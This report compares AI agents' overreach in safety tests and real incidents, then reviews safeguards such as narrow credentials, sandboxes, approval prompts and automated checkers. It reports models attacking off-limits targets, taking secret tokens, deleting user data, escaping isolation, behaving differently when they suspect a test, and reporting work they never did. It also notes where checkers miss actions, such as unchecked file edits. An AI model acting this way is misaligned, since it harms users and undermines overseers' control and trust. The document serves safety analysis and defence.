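GPT-6 Astra tried to put malicious code into an outsider's project in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). No real developer was at risk, because another language model simulated every outside system.

The conditions for Astra and Sol matched fairly well. Both ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs that block hacking activity, and both had the same step limit. GPT-5.5 ran on fewer scenarios, so its zero is less certain. The test fixed each model's starting point and permissions, but the simulation varied after that because the model running it improvised its replies and sometimes rewound a run to correct a mistake.

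Souly and colleagues ran follow-up tests on the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early trials. They added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks of the most serious kind fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Because the sentence changed no permissions, much of Astra's behaviour depended on how it interpreted a boundary that the original instructions had left slightly open.

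In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82 per cent of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The reply was always an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44 per cent of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. Astra was both more likely to ask and more likely to attack, so it is hard to rank the models from careful to reckless.

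The models also differed in the institute's earlier runs on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and Sol took two, according to the institute's account, quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026).

### OpenAI's tests put the two models in the opposite order

A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with Sol on several kinds of overreach, and Astra does better on every measure in this table.

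| What OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking an off-limits service during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looking for a way round a barrier, such as an "access denied" error | 64% | 19% |
| Retrying or bypassing an action that an automated reviewer had refused | 5% | 0% |
| Any unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| A destructive action in that office work | 2.9% | 0.0% |
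| A serious flag on past coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

For the test in the first row, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the set of tasks behind the Hugging Face break-in. It planted a second flag in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. Breaking into that service took real effort but was easier than solving the assigned problem. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in more than half of the runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent of runs.

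This is better evidence of disposition than the institute's result, because Astra is the more capable hacker. In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute reports that Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, whereas Sol failed every time. Of the two models, only Astra left the planted service alone, even though it could have attacked it more easily. In the institute's comparison, Astra's result could reflect either ability or disposition. Many runs there ended when the model failed to set up an account under a false identity, so a more skilled model would get further even if both were equally willing.

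The two results are compatible, and they show that a model's disposition depends on the situation. Training may explain the difference. OpenAI says it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they arise in other tasks, and a planted service inside the test's own infrastructure may resemble those cases more than a stranger's software project does. This is a guess, and the two tests also differ in their instructions and in what the model knew about earlier attempts. A company choosing between Sol and Astra would reach opposite conclusions depending on which test it read about.

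### Overwriting a user's work

The tests closest to the PocketOS and Antigravity incidents concern users' data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card explains that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to run a command that permanently deletes work. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task, so it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits.

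OpenAI measures accidental destruction in a similar way. Testers plant changes and data in the model's working environment, and the model must complete its task without overwriting them. One score counts only whether the planted material survives. An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score, so OpenAI also reports a combined score that requires the agent to complete the task as well. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol is slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at preserving the material and level with it on the combined score. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious but dropped those instructions for GPT-5.6, so the comparison may not be purely between models.

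OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, although it describes the absolute rates as low. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one user's report that the agent said it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" and emptied database tables, much as the new developer said he had done in 2017. Another user, the investor Matt Shumer, reported losing almost all the files on his Mac while using full-access mode, so this was also a permission failure. A few complaints about a popular product can't show whether Sol deletes files more often than other models.

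The figures for office work in the table come from simulated email, messaging, sales and project management programs. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, with vague instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. Without a policy telling the models when to ask the user first, the overall rate of unintended outcomes ranged from 3.4 per cent for Astra to 19.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model. The three GPT-5.6 models, Luna, Sol and Terra, each took destructive actions in 2 to 3 per cent of cases.

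InjecAgent tests only for attacks. These office tasks partly fill that gap, but they are one developer's tests of its own models.

### A test of two companies' models

The UK AI Security Institute has also compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In that test, a model had to find hidden flags in simulated systems by a defined route and under clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often each of five models used a shortcut, a workaround or an action that the rules prohibited:

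- GPT-5.4: 14.1 per cent
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6 per cent
- GPT-5.5: 11.4 per cent
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1 per cent
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8 per cent

GPT-5.4's figure comes from 475 runs. If the other models had about as many, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gaps between the three OpenAI models could easily be. The worst model cheated less than twice as often as the best, whereas in the test with the outside developer, Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's.

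When all five models cheat at broadly similar rates, their differences probably matter less than what they share, including the design of the tasks and whatever the two companies' training methods have in common.

### Models that notice the test

All of these comparisons use simulations or planted opportunities to misbehave, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. It might be more careful during the test because someone is grading it, or less careful because nothing it damages is real.

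Compared with the older models, Astra more often discussed whether its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes justified an attack by saying they were. Souly and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their result, since it may account for some of the gap between the models. But Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. For example, it declared one string fake for having 63 characters when the string had 64.

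The system card gives the institute's results from an earlier, less realistic simulation, in which Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. After the institute made the simulation more convincing, the rate was 29 per cent. If Astra attacked only when it recognised that it was in a simulation, one would expect the rate to have fallen. However, the institute changed other things between the two versions, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

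Low rates of bad behaviour have the same weakness. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 per cent for Sol. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of Apollo's samples that it was being tested. Apollo, which also had only three days to test the model, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

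OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by using real work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had both models produce the next turn with simulated tools. A monitoring program looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times. If both models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. Leaving out the tasks in which either model mentioned being tested made little difference.

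However, some of the improvement could come from misbehaviour becoming harder to spot. OpenAI judged these cases from the model's written reasoning, and it says in the same document that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The planted-service test is less open to this objection because an attack shows up in the model's commands.

OpenAI also chose most of these tests and has a commercial interest in its newest model looking safer. But it did include the institute's unfavourable results, and it reported that Astra set off more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking, Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. This resembles what happened at PocketOS, and it would not show up in a comparison of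 total flags alone.

Finally, the hacking tests ran without safeguards that are in place for ordinary users, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how often a paying customer would see an attack.

### Why a gap between models doesn't make permissions less important

Despite these limits, the evidence is good enough to conclude that access alone doesn't explain what agents do. Models with the same access behaved differently in several tests, and the planted-service result is hard to explain by differences in ability. A model's disposition separately affects what it does. This distinguishes agents from scripts but not from employees, since two people with the same password may also behave very differently. Because disposition matters, a company can change its risk by upgrading its agent, even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

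The experiments gave every model the same access, so they couldn't measure the effect of changing it. They therefore don't show that permissions matter less than the choice of model. A narrower token at PocketOS would have prevented any model from deleting the volume.

A better experiment would vary both the model and its permissions. OpenAI's office test comes closest, because OpenAI ran it with and without the policy on asking the user first. That policy is an instruction, not a limit on access, but the results show how the effects of two remedies can overlap. Giving Sol the policy cut its overall rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent. Switching to Astra without the policy cut the rate to 3.4 per cent, and doing both cut it to 3.0 per cent. Either change alone brought the measured rate for destructive actions to zero.

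A rate of zero in a limited test does not guarantee a rate of zero in wider use, and even a low rate can produce many flags over enough tasks. Based on the models' rates of serious flags on OpenAI's past coding tasks, a company could expect about 630 such flags from Astra over a million similar tasks, compared with about 1,350 from Sol. The damage from the flagged actions would still depend on what the agent had access to.

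## Which safeguards work, and where should safety effort go?

Long before AI agents existed, companies used narrow credentials, separate test systems, backups and second signatures to protect themselves from faulty scripts and tired employees. Most of these safeguards would have stopped at least one well-known agent incident. But few have a measured effect, and many of the measurements come from Anthropic, which sells one of the tools involved.

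### Limiting what an agent can reach

Narrower credentials would have prevented both the PocketOS deletion and the clear-out of Summer Yue's inbox. They would have been easy to choose because both jobs were narrow.

Open-ended jobs are harder to safeguard. An agent that tidies a folder needs permission to delete files, and that permission also covers files the user wants to keep but forgot to mention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that agents did more than participants had asked while staying within their permissions. Developers also design agents to look for another way to do a task after a user refuses a request. This is useful if the user only wanted to protect one file, but not if they objected to what the agent was trying to do.

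In a sandbox, the operating system confines a program to certain files and network addresses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why an agent's sandbox needs both limits. Without the network limit, an agent could send out any secret it can read, and without the file limit, it could tamper with the system and escape. The agent can work within these limits without asking permission, which cut permission requests by 84 per cent in Anthropic's own use. That figure doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented.

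Anthropic also keeps important credentials out of the sandbox when Claude Code, its coding agent, runs on the company's servers. The agent gets a limited substitute credential, and a separate program checks the agent's request, for example that it is sending code only to the agreed place, before adding the real one. This most directly addresses the token search at PocketOS, because the agent can't search the place where the real credential is kept. Limiting the agent to its project folder might not have been enough there, since people often leave tokens in project folders.

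A sandbox can also cover less than its user assumes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while the agent's file-editing tools and connections to other services still run directly on the user's machine. Other set-ups enclose the whole program, but even these can have flaws, as OpenAI discovered when its agents reached Hugging Face.

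Separating test systems from production, as Replit has since done, would have prevented its agent from deleting production data. Credentials have to be separated too, because PocketOS already had a staging environment when its agent found a token that worked outside it.

### Making damage reversible

The great advantage of soft deletes and separate backups is that they don't require anyone to predict what an agent will do. If Railway's 48-hour soft delete had covered deletions made through its API in April 2026, Crane could probably have restored his database within minutes, since he noticed the loss at once.

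A recovery window is much less useful when nobody notices the problem. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* describes a developer who learned what an agent had set up only six months later, when an unnecessary $2,400 cloud bill arrived. A spending limit would have helped, but a soft delete would not.

Backups also need protection from the agent, as the PocketOS case showed. A backup is safest when the agent can't access any credential that could delete it.

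The Stack argues that companies need a tool that can undo an agent's specific actions. This is harder than restoring a backup, which also discards whatever other people did after the backup was made. Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can unsend an email that a customer has read, and the gym agent couldn't restore the stranger's place on the waiting list. Wang and colleagues point out that undoing an action depends on what the action left intact, so designers have to provide for it in advance. For example, they could let an agent archive messages but not erase them, or draft emails but not send them.

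### Review and approval

A second approval would have had a good chance of stopping Kiro from deleting the Cost Explorer environment. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and, with it, the engineer's place in the approval process. A rule meant to involve two people was satisfied even though one of them was no longer making the decision.

Giving the agent its own account would avoid some of this confusion. The system could then require a person to approve every change from that account, and never count the agent as one of the two reviewers. Amazon has since tightened its peer review. Amazon, Replit and Railway have not published incident counts from before and after their changes, so the case for all three remedies rests on reasoning about how they work.

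Approval steps within the agent's own software are more common and much weaker. People who see the same kind of request all day tend to stop reading it, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if only 3 per cent of requests were bad. But users also avoid the requests by starting a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks.

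Anthropic's controlled study is better evidence. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. They refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

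An automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Adding a human reviewer would barely have helped, because testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the checker missed.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so clicking "approve" put nothing of theirs at risk. A developer whose own customer records could be damaged might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it was about to make the automated checker the default.

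An independent experiment produced results more favorable to human reviewers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, assigned 113 people without software backgrounds to one of three arrangements: approving each action themselves, having a model review each action, or writing standing rules in advance. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request.

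The standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. People approving each action did about as well as automated review. One likely reason this differs from Anthropic's result is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's study deserved a refusal, while Anthropic's testers met one bad request among many routine ones. People are better at noticing problems that are common, and a good agent should rarely cause them.

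The standing rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The software still had to ask them, and people approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules.

The wording of approval requests is another problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, requests didn't explain what would happen. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in current products show only a one-line command.

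Fewer and more informative approval requests should work better. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are clearly reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should also show whether the user could recover from the action. No one has yet shown that either change reduces real damage.

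### A stop control that works

Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control of a system generally did so from outside the interaction, as Yue did after her typed orders failed. A stop button should therefore end the program or cancel its credentials instead of sending the model another message to interpret.

A stop control doesn't help if the action takes nine seconds, and it works only if somebody decides to use it. OpenAI staff could have stopped the tests two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but they saw no need. Automatic limits don't depend on anyone deciding to act. Claude Code, for example, returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. A similar limit could have helped with Knight Capital's router.

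*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users switch on automatic approval more often than newcomers, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned to watch the work as a whole instead of judging every step. This approach seems a sensible use of limited attention, though the data don't show whether it prevents harm.

### Written instructions and training

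Written rules are only advisory, as Crane said, but they can still have a large effect. In OpenAI's simulated office work, a policy on when to ask the user cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unintended outcomes by more than half. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, one extra sentence about scope prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's most serious attacks. Anyone can add such a sentence in a minute, so it is well worth doing.

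Because some failures remain, nobody should rely on an instruction to protect something irreplaceable. Wang and colleagues explain that a prohibition in a prompt reaches the model through the same channel as the task, and the model weighs one against the other. Instructions are best for rules that nobody can express as a permission setting, such as "ask me if you're not sure which customer I mean".

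Developers can also train models to ask before doing something irreversible, and current agents seem to need this training. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work on the same code) or rolling back a release. None of the tasks involved an attacker. They were based on documented incidents, including GitLab's 2017 data deletion, and on known software behaviour.

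For each task, the researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction but kept the system and the correct action the same. Some versions named the exact item to change, while others used phrases that could mean several things, such as "the old one". When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the combination.

Vague descriptions of the target did the most harm. Signs that a mistake would affect a shared or production system barely made the agents more reluctant to act, though one would want an employee to be more careful in that situation. The error rates were high partly because most of the instructions were deliberately vague and the agents ran without approval steps, so these rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary work.

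Tests like this can protect people only indirectly, by giving developers a target for training and letting buyers compare products on the kind of mistake that deleted PocketOS's database. The effect of that training is harder to measure. Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's office tests, but the two models differ in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any one change in training.

### Automated checks on proposed actions

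In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model checks some of the agent's actions before they happen, while others, such as reading files, skip the check. Anthropic shows the checker the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

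The company based the rules partly on its own incidents. In one, an agent got an authorisation error and began searching settings files for other tokens, much as PocketOS's agent later did. Auto mode is supposed to block this. It wouldn't have helped Crane, though, because he was running a Claude model inside Cursor, another company's tool.

The checker's measured performance varies enormously with the test:

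| Test | Share of dangerous actions that the checker missed |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements to the checker | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the study with paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted | 17% |
| An independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The last figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). They gave Claude Code vague requests to clean up or restart things when similar items belonging to other people were nearby. They warn that their result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they designed the test to be difficult. They also tested an early version of the checker, which Anthropic has since changed.

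The test exposed a gap in auto mode, which doesn't check edits to files inside the project folder, on the assumption that users can review and reverse them. Some of the test's project folders held files that controlled live jobs or stored data. When the usual command was missing, the agent edited the file instead, and the change went through unchecked. Among the actions that the checker did examine, it missed 70 per cent of the unsafe ones and blocked 32 per cent of the safe ones.

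A checker needs little information about the user to recognise a command that wipes a disk. But if someone asks an agent to "cancel my job", the danger is that the agent cancels the wrong one, and the command looks the same either way. The same problem appeared in Anthropic's own data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

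Automated checks are a good default for people who would otherwise approve everything, but for important production systems, Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions. This is consistent with its study, because a person who has to approve three important changes a week is much better able to review them carefully than one who has already clicked through 50 requests that day.

### Where should the effort go?

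Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for ordinary engineering in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and want institutions to become more resilient, meaning better able to limit harm and recover from it. They argue that companies can control AI through least privilege (giving a system only the access it needs), monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs, and not only by perfecting the model or having a person watch every decision.

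They argue that the model often lacks the necessary context. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing department from a fraudster, so some defences have to be outside the model, such as in the recipient's spam filter. The same is true of many accidents. The token alone gave PocketOS's agent no reliable sign that Crane meant it only for web addresses, but Railway could have enforced that limit.

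Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to have good reasons to control AI, because badly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be worth using. The evidence is mixed. Replit and Railway fixed their products quickly after public embarrassment. But many users switch off protections to save time, and the person who makes that choice isn't always the one harmed. For example, the rental customers who arrived to find no booking had not chosen PocketOS's coding tool.

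Government guidance mostly supports the engineering view. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want organisations to rely on their existing security frameworks, and David C likewise advises limiting the damage from prompt injection instead of waiting for a better model.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own products. The company argues that safety depends on fixed limits on files, networks and the environment in which the agent runs, and that permission requests and the model's own safeguards are not enough. The argument is somewhat more credible coming from Anthropic, because a company that trains models might be expected to trust training more.

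Wang and colleagues put the design of each deployment first. They argue that the same model can fail differently in two companies, depending on how much it does between human checks and whether anyone can reverse the result. For example, the OpenAI agent that bought eggs for a journalist would have returned a list if it had been able to report its findings but not buy anything.

They also criticise four common reasons for confidence: a lower level of autonomy, an approval step, a good score on a model safety test, and a long period without trouble. Their incidents include failures that each of these would have missed. But they have no cases of the same model doing the same task under two set-ups, so they can't say how much the set-up matters compared with the model. They propose running that experiment.

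One reason to improve the model's own conduct is that no permission setting can express everything a user means by "tidy this up". Agents also sometimes get past the settings that do exist. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* attributes recent incidents partly to a "deeper inability to follow instructions and reason about operational context". Its recommendations go beyond the model, though, and include access controls that fit the task, agents that halt safely when they can't finish, and failure reports that users can verify.

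Improving a model also protects people who never change their settings. In a test by Trajectory Labs, hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03 per cent of attempts when it had full access, and in 5.83 per cent when an automated reviewer checked its actions. Against Anthropic's latest models, the instructions succeeded in an average of 0.09 per cent of attempts with no additional safeguards, and never with auto mode on. If these figures are right, the model made more difference than the reviewer. But Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run the test, and OpenAI changed its reviewer shortly before the results came out.

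These positions are easier to reconcile if each party is responsible for what it can change, since Crane couldn't retrain Claude and Anthropic couldn't limit what a Railway token could do. A company that uses agents should put credentials and recovery first, because these protect it from any model and from its own staff. Platforms such as Railway and Replit can do even more, since one safe default protects every customer. Model developers should concentrate on problems that permissions handle badly, such as vague requests, workarounds and false reports.

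That order could change if agents regularly found ways around well-built sandboxes, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Permissions would then protect less, and safety would depend more on how the model behaves. So far, most of the known losses have happened where nobody had set the relevant limits.

### What incident reports should record

Better records would help settle these arguments. A useful report would fill the gaps that Wang and colleagues found in their two databases by stating how independently the agent was working, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether anyone could undo the outcome and who bore the harm. It would also include:

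- The model, its version and the software running it.
- The exact instructions, including standing rules and any text that the software had shortened or dropped.
- Every credential the agent could reach, what each one allowed, and how the agent got the one it used.
- The full log of actions and results, with any reasoning the model wrote beforehand. Explanations that the agent gave afterwards belong in a separate place.
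- Who or what approved the action, and how many requests that person had already seen that day.
- Which safeguards were present, and whether each one worked, failed or was switched off.
- How much data or money was lost in the end, with a later update if someone recovered it.

Companies should also record the total number of tasks and the cases in which a safeguard worked. Without a record of those cases, nobody can distinguish a safeguard that prevented a hundred deletions from one that never had a deletion to prevent.

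### Matching safeguards to failures

In the table, "model developer" means a company that trains models, such as OpenAI, and "platform" means a company that supplies the agent software or the system the agent acts on. Some companies are both.

| Failure | Most promising safeguard | Who can apply it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a credential meant for something else | Narrow tokens, and secrets stored outside the agent's reach | Platform and user | Good reasoning and clear cases, but no measured effect on harm |
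| Test work reaches production | Separate systems with separate credentials | Platform and user | Clear cases from both scripts and agents, but no before-and-after counts |
| The agent destroys data | Soft delete, and backups that the agent can't delete | Platform and user | Strong case evidence, including the recoveries at DigitalOcean and PocketOS |
| The agent guesses what a vague request means | A policy on when to ask, better training and an automated check | All three | Measured in tests, but the checker's results vary widely |
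| A dangerous request gets approval by habit | Fewer and clearer requests, with an automated check on the rest | Platform | One large company study supports the check, while Yan's smaller study found no clear advantage over people |
| The agent ignores an order to stop | A control that ends the program or cancels its credentials | Platform and user | A few cases |
| The agent obeys an outsider's hidden text | Less access after reading untrusted text, and models trained to resist | Platform and model developer | Training looks effective in one commissioned test, while the access limit rests on expert judgement |
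| The agent reports work it never did | Checks of the system itself instead of the agent's report | User and platform | Tests show that the problem is real, but not how much the checks help |
| Agents escape isolation or work together without permission | Stronger isolation, separate credentials and alarms that stop the run | Platform and model developer | One major incident, plus OpenAI's own tests afterwards |
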